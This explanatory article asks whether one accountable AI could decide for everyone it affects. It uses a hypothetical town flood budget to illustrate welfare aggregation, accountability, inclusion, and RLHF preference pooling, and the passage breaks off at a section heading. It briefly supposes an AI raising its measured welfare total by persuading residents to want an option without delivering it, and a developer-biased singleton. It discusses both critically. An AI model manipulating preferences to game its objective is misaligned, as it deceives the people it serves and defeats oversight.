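# Can one accountable AI decide for everyone it affects?

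## What it means for one AI to decide for a group

Collective decision-making is the choice of one outcome for people who want different things. Towns, companies and states usually leave it to votes, committees, officials or markets. Economists and AI researchers have described another arrangement in which one decision-maker finds out what everybody wants, works out what each option would lead to, and chooses for all of them. A single AI system with that job is a central decision-maker. The affected people are everyone whose life its choice changes, including people nobody can ask, such as small children.

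An AI that decides for a group has to choose well, which requires knowing the facts and what people want. It also has to be accountable, meaning that someone outside it must be able to examine the choice, ask for reasons and act on a bad answer. Both requirements depend on the same information, but in different forms. An estimate that exists only in a model's internal workings may be accurate enough to guide the choice but useless to a councillor or judge who has to check it.

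### A town with one flood budget

A hypothetical town of 1,000 people can spend its flood budget on one of three options: a sea wall at the harbour, new drains in the valley, or a tax refund. Two hundred residents live by the harbour, 320 in the valley and 480 on the hill. The table shows how much each option benefits one resident of each district, in units of £100.

| District | Residents | Sea wall | Drains | Tax refund |
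|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 200 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Valley | 320 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hill | 480 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Town total** | **1,000** | **2,320** | **2,480** | **1,280** |

Each total is the benefit per person times the number of residents, added up across the three districts. The total for drains is 2,480 (£248,000), which is 160 (£16,000) more than the total for the wall.

The harbour's 10 for the wall is an expected benefit. The wall is worth 20 to a harbour resident if a storm surge comes and nothing if none comes, and the probability of a surge is 0.5, so the expected benefit is 20 × 0.5 = 10. The other entries are the same with or without a surge. Drains are the best choice if the town doesn't know whether a surge will come. If it knew one was coming, the wall would win easily with a total of 4,320, and if it knew none was coming, the wall would come last with 320.

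The figures also show how much each resident gains or loses, which an ordinary vote would miss. Each district has a different favourite, and a ballot on first choices would select the refund, with 480 votes, although it has the lowest total. A hill resident gains only £100 from getting the refund instead of drains, while a valley resident loses £400 from the same change, but the ballot counts their votes equally.

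### The general model

The same structure fits any group. There are $n$ affected people, a set of options $A$ and a set $S$ of possible states of the world. A state of the world consists of the facts that settle what each option would lead to; the town has two, surge and no surge. Each person $i$ has a utility $u_i(a,s)$ for option $a$ in state $s$. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. It says more than a preference, which is only the person's ranking of the possible outcomes. The decision-maker assigns each state a probability $p(s)$, and a rule then picks an option. If the rule is to add up expected utilities, with a weight $w_i$ on each person, it picks the option with the highest value of

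$$W(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \sum_{s \in S} p(s)\,u_i(a,s).$$

With every weight equal to 1, this formula produces the bottom row of the table.

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Adding up the utilities is one such rule. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) also describes the Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person. The paper notes that when utility rises linearly with consumption, maximising the sum means maximising total consumption, whoever gets it. The town's table is a sum of this kind, since it counts a pound to a harbour resident the same as a pound to anyone else. Engineers now use the framework too. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) applies it to systems that allocate goods or services among many users. Each user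 has a cost function over outcomes (in effect, utility with the sign reversed), and a rule turns all the cost functions into one social ranking. That ranking must order every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

To use the formula, the central decision-maker has to know who is affected and how much weight to give each person, and choosing the weights is a moral question that data can't settle. It also has to know the options, including any that nobody has yet proposed, the probability of each state, and what each option would do in each state. Finally, it needs each person's utility for each option in each state, on a scale that allows comparison between people. For the town, that makes 1,000 × 3 × 2 = 6,000 utilities. The table has only nine entries because it treats everyone in a district as alike, although in a real valley some people have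 cellars and others live on the third floor.

What the utilities measure also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, from all-things-considered preferences, which also include moral and social views. A hill resident may believe that the town ought to protect the harbour first, but the town's table records welfare, so the hill's 0 for the wall leaves that belief out.

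Nobody can observe these quantities directly. Economists who study the design of institutions start from this problem, and *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) restates it: a planner has a rule that assigns the best outcomes to each possible combination of people's preferences, but cannot observe which combination is the true one. The planner therefore has to get the information from the people who hold it, through a procedure that they are willing to take part in honestly, or at least one that leads to the right outcome whatever they privately know. An AI that decides for the town likewise cannot directly observe the residents' preferences or next winter's weather.

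The same paper calls a rule "dictatorial" if it always selects whatever one particular person likes best. One AI choosing for a thousand people is not dictatorial in this sense as long as everyone's utilities affect the result, but it is if its rule follows one person's ranking, such as its developer's.

The model also assumes that people's utilities are set before the decision-maker arrives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that an AI system can shape the preferences it observes, for example through personalised persuasion, and that satisfying a preference it induced is not the same as making the person's life go well. A system could raise the measured total by persuading the hill residents to want drains, without building any.

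### From the benevolent planner to the single AI

The idea of adding up everyone's welfare and acting on the total comes from utilitarian moral philosophy. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and, in the twentieth century, Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk) says they took the adding-up for granted. Economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto did not, because a person's choices show which of two things that person prefers, but not whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Without such comparisons, the sum has no meaning.

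In 1938 Abram Bergson offered a way round the difficulty by replacing the sum with a general social welfare function, whose form depends on the ethical values chosen. Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. According to Duke University lecture slides (2023), their position was that each set of ethical values can give its own function, and the economist works out what follows from it. This made the planner of economic theory respectable again but left open what the planner should maximise. Samuelson assigned that choice to society. The economist Charles Manski observes in a 2025 working paper that society has not supplied an answer, because terms such as "general welfare" are too vague, so economists have had to hypothesise welfare functions instead. Anyone who builds a central decision-maker faces the same problem, and has to specify what it should maximise precisely enough to compute.

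John Harsanyi brought the sum back with a proof, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that every person, and the decision-maker too, obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that each ranks uncertain prospects by the average utility they offer. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one prospect to another, the decision-maker does too. Then the decision-maker's utility function must be a weighted sum of individual ones:

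$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The argument relies on probabilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the same is true of the decision-maker. Unanimity makes the decision-maker's utility depend on the individual utilities. For that dependence to hold for every possible mixture of outcomes, the decision-maker must combine the individual utilities linearly, as a weighted sum does.

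The theorem does not fix the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, because an impartial judge should reason as if equally likely to be any member of the group. The theorem also requires everyone to hold the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, so it does not cover disagreement about facts. If harbour residents put the chance of a surge at 0.8 and hill residents put it at 0.2, the theorem does not apply to the town, even if each resident is perfectly rational.

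Economists have mostly used the social planner as a benchmark. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), for example, examines how much AI capacity private investors would install and whether a social planner could do better with the same installation costs and limits on human control. Under the conditions of its model, a small coordinated cut below the level that investors choose would raise human welfare. The comparison measures how far the market falls short without requiring anyone to appoint a planner. Some specialists in public finance objected even to this use of the planner, complaining that economists gave advice as if a benevolent despot employed them, when they should have studied the political institutions that make the decisions.

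With AI, people might be able to build the planner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the full version of this proposal, in which humanity builds one powerful system, a "singleton", that infers the preferences of all humans, uses them to estimate a social welfare function for humanity, and optimises its best estimate. If it worked, they write, it might be the ideal utilitarian central planner that welfare economists could only dream of. But they reject the proposal. They argue that many people's preferences are incomplete, and that comparing utilities between people needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide. They also argue, in a version of Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, that the computation would be intractable. Finally, they argue that no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, so the likelier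 outcome is a "tyranny of creator values".

These objections differ in scope. The objection about comparing utilities applies to the town as much as to humanity, because the flood table already counts a pound in the harbour the same as a pound on the hill. The objection about incentives is strongest against a system that would govern everyone. A town council that commissions software to divide a flood budget is subject to election law and audits, and there is far less to gain by seizing control of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that their arguments are brief and not meant as a decisive case for any particular thesis.

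Korinek and Balwit raise a related worry from welfare economics. In their benchmark, ideal social alignment, society has a complete ranking of all relevant choices and itself creates, operates and fully controls the AI. A perfect altruist who ran the system according to society's preferences would do equally well. But if the altruist is wrong about those preferences, or the preferences change, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator", even with the same good intentions. Korinek and Balwit see a significant risk of this wherever no democratic process can correct the error.

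### What accountability requires

Accountability is one such means of correction, but the word is useful only if it is defined narrowly. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it, for the study of European institutions, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

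Suppose that the system has chosen drains, and that it answers to the town council. It first has to tell the council the benefits, the probability of a surge, and how it used both to calculate the total. The councillors then ask questions, such as where the 0.5 came from and whether anyone spoke to the harbour's tenants as well as its owners. They then approve the decision or condemn it. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates this process from a mere exchange of information, though the forum need not impose any. Consequences can include fines, a minister's resignation, bad publicity, or a veto, by which the forum blocks or amends the decision. The veto is the easiest to apply to software, since a council can cancel the drains order, whereas a ruined career has no obvious equivalent for an AI system.

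The definition excludes several things that are often mistaken for accountability. Bovens complained in a later article that people use the word as a synonym for good governance, efficiency, responsiveness and much else. Publishing the town's table on a website is transparency, which a forum needs, but publication alone obliges nobody to study the table or respond to it. Surveying the residents beforehand is consultation, which informs a decision with their wishes but doesn't make anyone justify the result. An instruction to spend at least a third of the budget on the harbour is control. Accountability comes mainly after the act, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses, although decision-makers who expect questions may act differently.

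Legitimacy, the right to decide for others, is also separate from accountability. If a contractor switches the system on without the council's permission, the system can still explain its decision fully to the auditors and accept their verdict, but it had no right to make that decision. An elected council that refuses to explain its flood policy has the right to decide but fails to account for its decision.

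The outcome of a decision does not show whether the system was accountable either. If the town lays drains and the surge comes, the drains are worth 2,480, while the wall would have been worth 4,320. The choice may still have been right on the evidence at the time, but a forum can establish that only if it can see the probability the system used and the grounds for it. A system that picked drains at random before a calm winter would have a good outcome but could not justify its choice.

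### One address for complaints

Alexander Hamilton made a serious argument for a single decision-maker in *The Federalist 70* (1788), where he defended the plan to give the United States one president, with no co-rulers and no council able to bind him. He argued that one person decides and acts faster than several, and that officials of equal rank tend to become rivals. He also argued that having more than one executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". In New York, for example, the governor shared the power of appointment with a council. After scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the people could not tell who was responsible. When one person holds the office, the public knows whom to watch and, if necessary, remove.

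Bovens describes the same difficulty in modern administration as the problem of many hands. A policy passes through many officials and committees, some of the people who shaped it leave before it takes effect, and outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. This can easily happen in flood protection, where a harbour authority wants the wall, a drainage board wants the drains, and a finance office wants the refund. If the water comes in, each can blame the others. A single system that weighs all three options removes the quarrel between agencies and gives every resident the same place to complain.

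Hamilton's argument supports this arrangement less than it seems to. He made it only for the executive. He wanted a legislature to have many members, because there haste usually does more harm than good and differences of opinion "promote deliberation and circumspection". Weighing the harbour against the hill is legislative work in this sense, so his reasoning supports having one body carry out the drains scheme more than having one body choose it. He also counted secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to explain. And he thought a single officeholder safer partly because one man cannot gather as much influence as several acting together, a limit that does not apply to an AI system dealing with every resident at once.

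He allowed one exception, which fits the AI case closely. Because the king of England was by law unaccountable, he thought it wise to give the king a council that could answer to the nation for its advice. If an AI system cannot itself bear consequences, it is more like the king than the president, and having a single place to complain is of little use unless a person or an institution answers the complaints. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a preprint, goes further and claims to prove that beyond a certain degree of autonomy, AI agents can leave no identifiable party to hold responsible.

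A body that makes the whole decision has to know more than one that makes part of it. A drainage board can do its job knowing the valley, and a harbour authority knowing the sea front. Only a body that chooses among the wall, the drains and the refund has to weigh a harbour household's safety against a hill household's £200. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns of a political danger in handing that work to AI. It discusses nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people towards one option. It argues that if central AI systems designed nudges from their own evolving model of the world and of values, the result could be a dramatic abdication of sovereignty and a further threat to democratic accountability.

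When the decision-maker needs more information, so does the forum. Drains beat the wall by 160, so with 200 harbour residents, raising the harbour's figure from 10 to 10.8, or by £80 a person, would produce a tie. The system could have made an error that large in estimating either what harbour residents stand to lose or how likely a surge is, and a councillor couldn't tell which from the figure alone. To check it, a councillor needs the loss and the probability separately, with evidence for each that doesn't come from the system. Without that evidence, the council can confirm only that the system multiplied correctly.

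## Deciding who counts and how to weigh them

Before the town's system can estimate anyone's benefit, it needs a list of people, and that list alone can determine the result. Suppose a councillor argues that the 480 hill residents should have no part in a flood decision because they live too high to flood. Without them, the wall scores 2,320 and the drains 2,000, so the wall wins. If they are counted, their gains from the drains, only £100 each, put the drains ahead.

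### The all-affected principle

Political theorists often use the all-affected principle to decide who should be included. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the rule that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. A version appears in the Codex of Justinian, and many people credit the modern one to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately saw problems with it. People with similar interests in a city's schools may have very different interests in its zoning, so the electorate would change from one decision to the next. People who pay more tax could claim more votes. A Latin American friend also told Dahl, half seriously, that people in the friend's country should vote in US elections.

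A changing electorate is less of a problem for software, which can use a new list of who counts for every decision. It is harder to avoid the circularity that the philosopher Robert Goodin identified in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), Lagerspetz illustrates it with a choice between two options, one of which changes only A's situation and the other only B's. If people count only when the decision actually changes their situation, A alone should decide if the first option is chosen, and B alone if the second is. Nobody can then draw up the list until the decision is made, although both A and B plainly have an interest in it beforehand.

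The flood budget has the same problem. If the town builds the wall, people on the hill gain nothing, so the people affected are those in the harbour and the valley, and their total benefit is higher with the wall than with drains. If the town lays drains, everyone gains something, and the total benefit across all residents is higher with drains. Each option is therefore best for the people it affects, so a system instructed to serve "those affected" could defend either.

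Goodin's solution was to count everyone whom any possible decision might affect. That includes the whole town, and also people in other countries, because the flood money could have been spent there. He accepted that, ideally, almost everybody on earth would have a vote on almost every decision. He also admitted that this was not feasible and asked which practical arrangements would come closest. Lagerspetz agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but thinks it ruins the principle, because people wanted a way to draw boundaries and the consistent version doesn't provide one. It doesn't rank the approximations either. If the whole world can't vote on a town's drains, the county isn't necessarily the next best electorate, since whatever ruled out the world may rule out the county too.

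Goodin argued that including too many people does no harm, because those with no stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real voters act on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices and "nosy" preferences about how others live, so a million unaffected people could overrule a thousand affected ones. A decision-maker that adds up benefits comes closer to Goodin's assumption than an election does, because a person with nothing at stake adds zero to every option's total. But small errors matter more in such a system. If it wrongly credited a million outsiders with a benefit of 2p each from the wall, the error would add 200 to the wall's total and reverse the town's choice.

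Other critics doubt that being affected is the right test of who should have a say. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that supporters who use the principle to defend global democracy do not say precisely enough what is wrong with being affected. In Robert Nozick's well-known example, four men want to marry the same woman. Her decision affects all of them, but only she has the right to make it. A central decision-maker would therefore need to know which choices the group has no right to make before it started weighing people's interests.

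### People who cannot report

A person can have a say in a decision without having their welfare counted in it, or the reverse. Fung and Gray describe passive forms of influence, such as a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their decisions affect particular people. They call this weaker than a vote, but it is the strongest influence a small child can have. *Defining the demos* (2012) makes the underlying point that only agents can be enfranchised, and not everyone who has interests is an agent. A social welfare function needs only the interests, so the town's total can include a four-year-old, who has no vote, on the same terms as a councillor.

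A parent, an official or a statistical model still has to supply the child's figures. Lagerspetz, writing about future generations, calls such an arrangement surrogate representation. He says it may improve the decision morally but isn't a form of participation, because the people represented can't authorise whoever speaks for them. They also can't dismiss a proxy who does the job badly, so the forum that questions the system has to question the proxy too.

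Leaving people out does the most damage when it is uneven. If a fifth of every district were children and the system ignored them all, each total would fall by a fifth and drains would still win. If it missed 41 children in the valley and nobody else, the wall would win by 4. This can easily happen by accident, for example if the system uses a register that is most out of date in the district with the most new families.

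Future people raise a further problem. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so excluding them does not violate the all-affected principle. Philosophers often support claims like this by noting that today's choices help determine who will be born. That may justify denying future people a vote, but it doesn't help much in deciding the flood budget, because a wall that stands for eighty years protects whoever lives behind it. If the table's figures held for later residents, the decision would depend on a forecast of where people will live. An extra 21 people at the harbour would be enough to make the wall the better choice, and every two extra people in the valley would offset one of them.

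People outside the jurisdiction can speak for themselves, but the council has no duty to listen to them. Suppose the new drains empty into a river that runs through a village downstream. If eighty villagers each lost £200, their losses would cancel the drains' lead of 160.

### The operator's goals and everyone's

Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment describes the village's problem. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on other people, and social alignment when it pursues society's goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it greatly increases political polarisation. If Mark minds, he gave the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he doesn't mind and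 carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

The difference lies in externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and get no compensation. Social alignment requires a system to balance these effects against its benefits as society would choose, which can mean accepting some of them. Korinek and Balwit say, for example, that a system which displaces some jobs may be well worth having if it creates enough value. A town system that served only its council would give no weight to its effects on the village.

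Society rarely has a complete ranking of its options, so Korinek and Balwit offer a fallback based on the comparisons its members agree on. Members may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about which of B and C is better. The shared comparisons form a partial ordering, and a system is socially aligned if it never chooses against that ordering. The ordering covers more comparisons if it requires only near-universal agreement instead of unanimity. Human rights are one way of writing down part of the ordering. Larger groups generally agree on less, so the ordering has more gaps for a nation than for a village.

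In the flood case, the fallback only rules out leaving the money unspent, since each of the three options helps somebody and hurts nobody in the town. The residents do not unanimously prefer any one of the three to another. Drains come closest, with 800 of the 1,000 residents preferring them to the wall. An 80% standard would therefore rule out the wall, even though the other 200 would lose £800 each. Agreement by headcount guards well against decisions that almost everyone would reject, but it is much less useful for choosing between serious proposals.

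### Why rankings are not enough

Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering because of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of at least three options into a group ranking, with no information for comparing one person's welfare with another's. The group ranking must be complete and consistent for every possible combination of individual rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* lists three further conditions that no such rule can meet together. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Non-dictatorship requires that no single person's ranking always prevail.

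Familiar voting methods fail in different ways. Pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle, as Condorcet noticed in 1785. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Counting only first choices breaks independence. In the town, the refund wins with 480 votes when all three options are on the ballot. If the wall is removed, the harbour's 200 votes go to drains, which then beat the refund by 520 to 480, even though nobody has changed their mind about drains or refunds.

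Some groups can avoid the problem the theorem describes. Majority voting would work in the town, because drains beat both of the other options head to head. But a system that has to decide many questions needs a rule that works for whatever rankings people have. More data and computing power won't remove the difficulty, because Arrow already assumes perfect information about everyone's rankings.

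One response is to give more votes to people with more at stake. Fung and Gray think influence in proportion to how much a decision affects someone is a more natural reading of the all-affected principle than equal votes, though harder to put into practice. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine several ways to do this. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's voting weight on a decision rises with how much it affects them relative to other people. Under the Equal Quantum Criterion, which they take from Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like.

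If a resident's stake is the gap between their best and worst options, it is 10 at the harbour, 4 in the valley and 2 on the hill. The wall wins a first-choice ballot with those weights, with 2,000 weighted votes against 1,280 for drains and 960 for the refund. Drains win on the sum of benefits because it also counts what people would get from their second choices. The sum needs no extra weights for stakes, since people with more to gain or lose already change the total more.

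### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if the individuals and the group all obey expected utility theory and the group respects unanimous preferences. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors fixed with their own proofs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the decision-maker violates the unanimity requirement only slightly, its rule stays close to a weighted sum.

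The theorem leaves the weights open, and a person's choices can't supply them. A utility function derived from choices has no natural unit or zero point. For any positive number $a_i$ and any number $b_i$, the function

$$\tilde{u}_i = a_i u_i + b_i$$

predicts exactly the same choices as $u_i$, including choices between gambles. Multiply every harbour resident's utilities by 1.2, and no observation of their behaviour could show that anything had changed. The sum changes, though. The wall now scores 2,720 and the drains 2,560.

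Scaling up the harbour residents' utilities is the same as giving them a larger weight. With a weight of $w$ on harbour residents and 1 on everyone else, the wall scores $2{,}000w + 320$ and the drains score $400w + 2{,}080$. They tie at $w = 1.1$, and the wall wins at any higher weight. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a version of the theorem that also requires the group's preferences to treat people symmetrically, which yields an unweighted sum. But symmetry helps only after someone has put the utilities in a common unit, because otherwise the sum gives equal weight to numbers whose scales are arbitrary.

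| Rule | Sea wall | Drains | Tax refund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice ballot | 200 | 320 | 480 | Refund |
| First-choice ballot, weighted by stake | 2,000 | 1,280 | 960 | Wall |
| Sum of benefits in £100 | 2,320 | 2,480 | 1,280 | Drains |
| The same sum, harbour weight 1.2 | 2,720 | 2,560 | 1,280 | Wall |
| Sum with each person's range set from 0 to 1 | 200 | 600 | 480 | Drains |

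The last row fixes the unit in a common way, by giving each person 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best, so that nobody's stake can exceed anyone else's. Drains still win, but the wall drops from a close second to a distant last, and it would stay there even if the town knew a surge was coming. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known methods of aggregation, including Harsanyi's, all sum comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. This makes it easier to locate the disagreement between the methods, but it doesn't settle which unit the town should use.

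The town's table uses pounds. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, discusses the objection that adding up effects in pounds or any other currency gives more weight to the wealthy, because willingness to pay rises with ability to pay. He quotes a review of criminal-justice policy that accepts the objection and gives the example of a cost-effectiveness analysis that would move police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one. If harbour residents are poorer than the rest of the town and £100 matters 1.2 times as much to them, the fourth row of the table is the right one to use.

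Economists have often defended adding up gains and losses in money by saying that the winners could compensate the losers. If the town switched from the wall to drains, the valley and the hill would together gain £176,000 and the harbour would lose £160,000, so the valley and the hill could compensate the harbour in full and have £16,000 left. The argument, which goes back to Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that the payment be possible. Unless the system can arrange the payment, the harbour bears the whole loss.

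The economist Amartya Sen more usefully proposed comparing people's utilities roughly. He showed that allowing comparisons between people gets round Arrow's theorem, while measuring strength of preference separately for each person does not. On his account of partial comparability, we specify a range of acceptable weights for people's utilities and rank one option above another only if it comes out better under every weighting in the range. So we don't need exact weights to say that Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome did not outweigh the other Romans' suffering.

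Suppose the council agrees only that no district's residents should count for more than twice as much as another's. The refund then ranks below both the wall and the drains under every permitted set of weights. The wall and the drains remain unranked, because a harbour weight above 1.1 reverses their order. This is a much better result than unanimity gave. The council now knows it has to decide whether the harbour's weight should be above 1.1, and anyone checking the decision can dispute that number.

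Some rules need a different kind of comparison. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a version of Manski's paper concerned with equity, contrasts Harsanyi with Rawls. Both claimed that people would agree on one rule, but Harsanyi expected them to choose the sum and Rawls the rule that protects the worst-off. Critics have asked how either could know. The town's table lists the comparable gains needed for the sum, but not how well off each person would be in total, which Rawls's rule requires. A council that wanted to follow Rawls would have to collect information about incomes, health and housing before its system could start.

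### What pooled feedback adds up

AI developers already aggregate preferences on a large scale, usually without explicitly choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the one they prefer. The developer pools these comparisons, uses them to fit a reward model that gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The standard fitting method assumes that all the comparisons come from one person who sometimes makes mistakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person the "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

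Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the comparisons come from people who disagree, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who needed the information.

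In the town, drains win 66% of their comparisons with the other two options, the refund 56% and the wall 28%, counting a tie as half a win. Drains come first by both the Borda count and the sum of benefits. Suppose the town then learns that a surge is certain, which raises the wall's total benefit to 4,320. Every resident still ranks the options in the same order, so the comparison results don't change, and the reward model still puts drains first and the wall last.

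Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the Borda count agrees with average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. The town doesn't meet this condition, because its residents differ by up to 10 over the wall but only by 2 over the refund. The researchers also proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about recent methods, noting that identical comparison data can come from populations with fundamentally different levels of welfare.

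Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score, which keeps disagreement visible. They tested it on a data set in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A version that estimated ranges and judged each answer by the low end of its range did so on 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Developers can use the method to find answers that people disagree about and investigate them, but not to determine how much weight each side deserves.

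Later work measures how much welfare pooling can lose. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) defines distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare that a voting rule delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the rule can end up with half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues calculate it for a model in which people choose with some randomness. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

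$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Randomness helps here, because people who care more about a difference choose more consistently, and their consistency reveals something about strength of preference. But the curve flattens out. Once someone picks $x$ almost every time, a still stronger preference hardly changes their answers.

They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

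$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. For $\beta = 5$ this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small minority with an intense preference. Suppose that 48 people in 1,000 value option $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 952 value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.02. Then every option wins about half its comparisons, and the data contain no sign that $a$ is special. Yet its average utility is 0.048, against 0.019 for each of the others.

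Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion can reach roughly $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount, when $\beta$ is large. It can grow exponentially with $\beta$ once training also has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit with or without this requirement. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, without scoring individual answers. These figures describe worst cases, built to expose a method's weaknesses, and are a poor guide to how much an ordinary chatbot loses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the model's own original distribution.

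*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also cites a result showing that pooled training departs from a simple average of people's choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how widely their preferences vary. This error therefore matters most in divided groups, and people who already agree hardly need a central decision-maker.

Even the best of these guarantees covers only the average. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. A method guaranteed to achieve at least half of the town's best possible total could still choose the refund, which scores 1,280 against 2,480 for drains and leaves the harbour with nothing.

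## Learning what each person wants

Every rule compared so far starts from people's utilities, so the town's system has to learn them. It can ask the residents, watch what they do, bring some of them together to discuss the options, or predict their answers from what it already knows about them. All four are forms of elicitation, which means any procedure for finding out preferences. They differ in the resources they need, what they miss, and whether anyone would notice a wrong answer, which matters a great deal for accountability. Some residents may lie to get their way, which is a separate problem, but even honest residents' preferences are hard to determine.

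### Asking

Suppose the system picks 20 of the 200 harbour residents at random and asks each of them what the wall is worth. The district's true average is 10, with a standard deviation of 4, so a typical resident's figure is about 4 away from the average. The error in a sample average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the system multiplies the average by 200 to get the district's total. The typical error in that total is therefore

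$$200\times\frac{4}{\sqrt{20}}\approx 179.$$

This error is larger than the 160 by which drains beat the wall. Adjusting for the 20 people being a tenth of the district lowers it only to about 170. Roughly one such sample in six would put the wall ahead by chance. To keep the error below 160 with 95% confidence, the system would have to ask roughly 66 harbour residents, and the samples from the valley and the hill would add more error.

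A council can calculate this kind of error from the number of people asked and the spread of their answers, so it doesn't have to trust the system. But the calculation assumes that the people chosen at random actually reply. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) reports that when the asset manager Vanguard piloted a scheme to let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible opted in. At that rate, a survey of the whole town would get 20 replies across all three districts. If the harbour residents who reply value the wall at 11 on average, the system will score the wall at 2,520 and choose it. A larger survey with the same bias would only make the mistake look more certain. The council could detect the bias by tracking down a few of the people who didn't reply, but that is slow and expensive.

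Many people also find it hard to put a figure in pounds on a sea wall. Choosing between two options is easier. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an experiment that used such choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website compared pairs of policies drawn from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs, and the 267 participants made 8,719 choices, or about 33 each. The estimated test-retest reliability of the group's overall preferences was 95.38%, so a short questionnaire can be enough to rank policies for a group. But each person compared very few of the possible pairs, and the choices don't record how strongly anyone felt.

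### When projects combine

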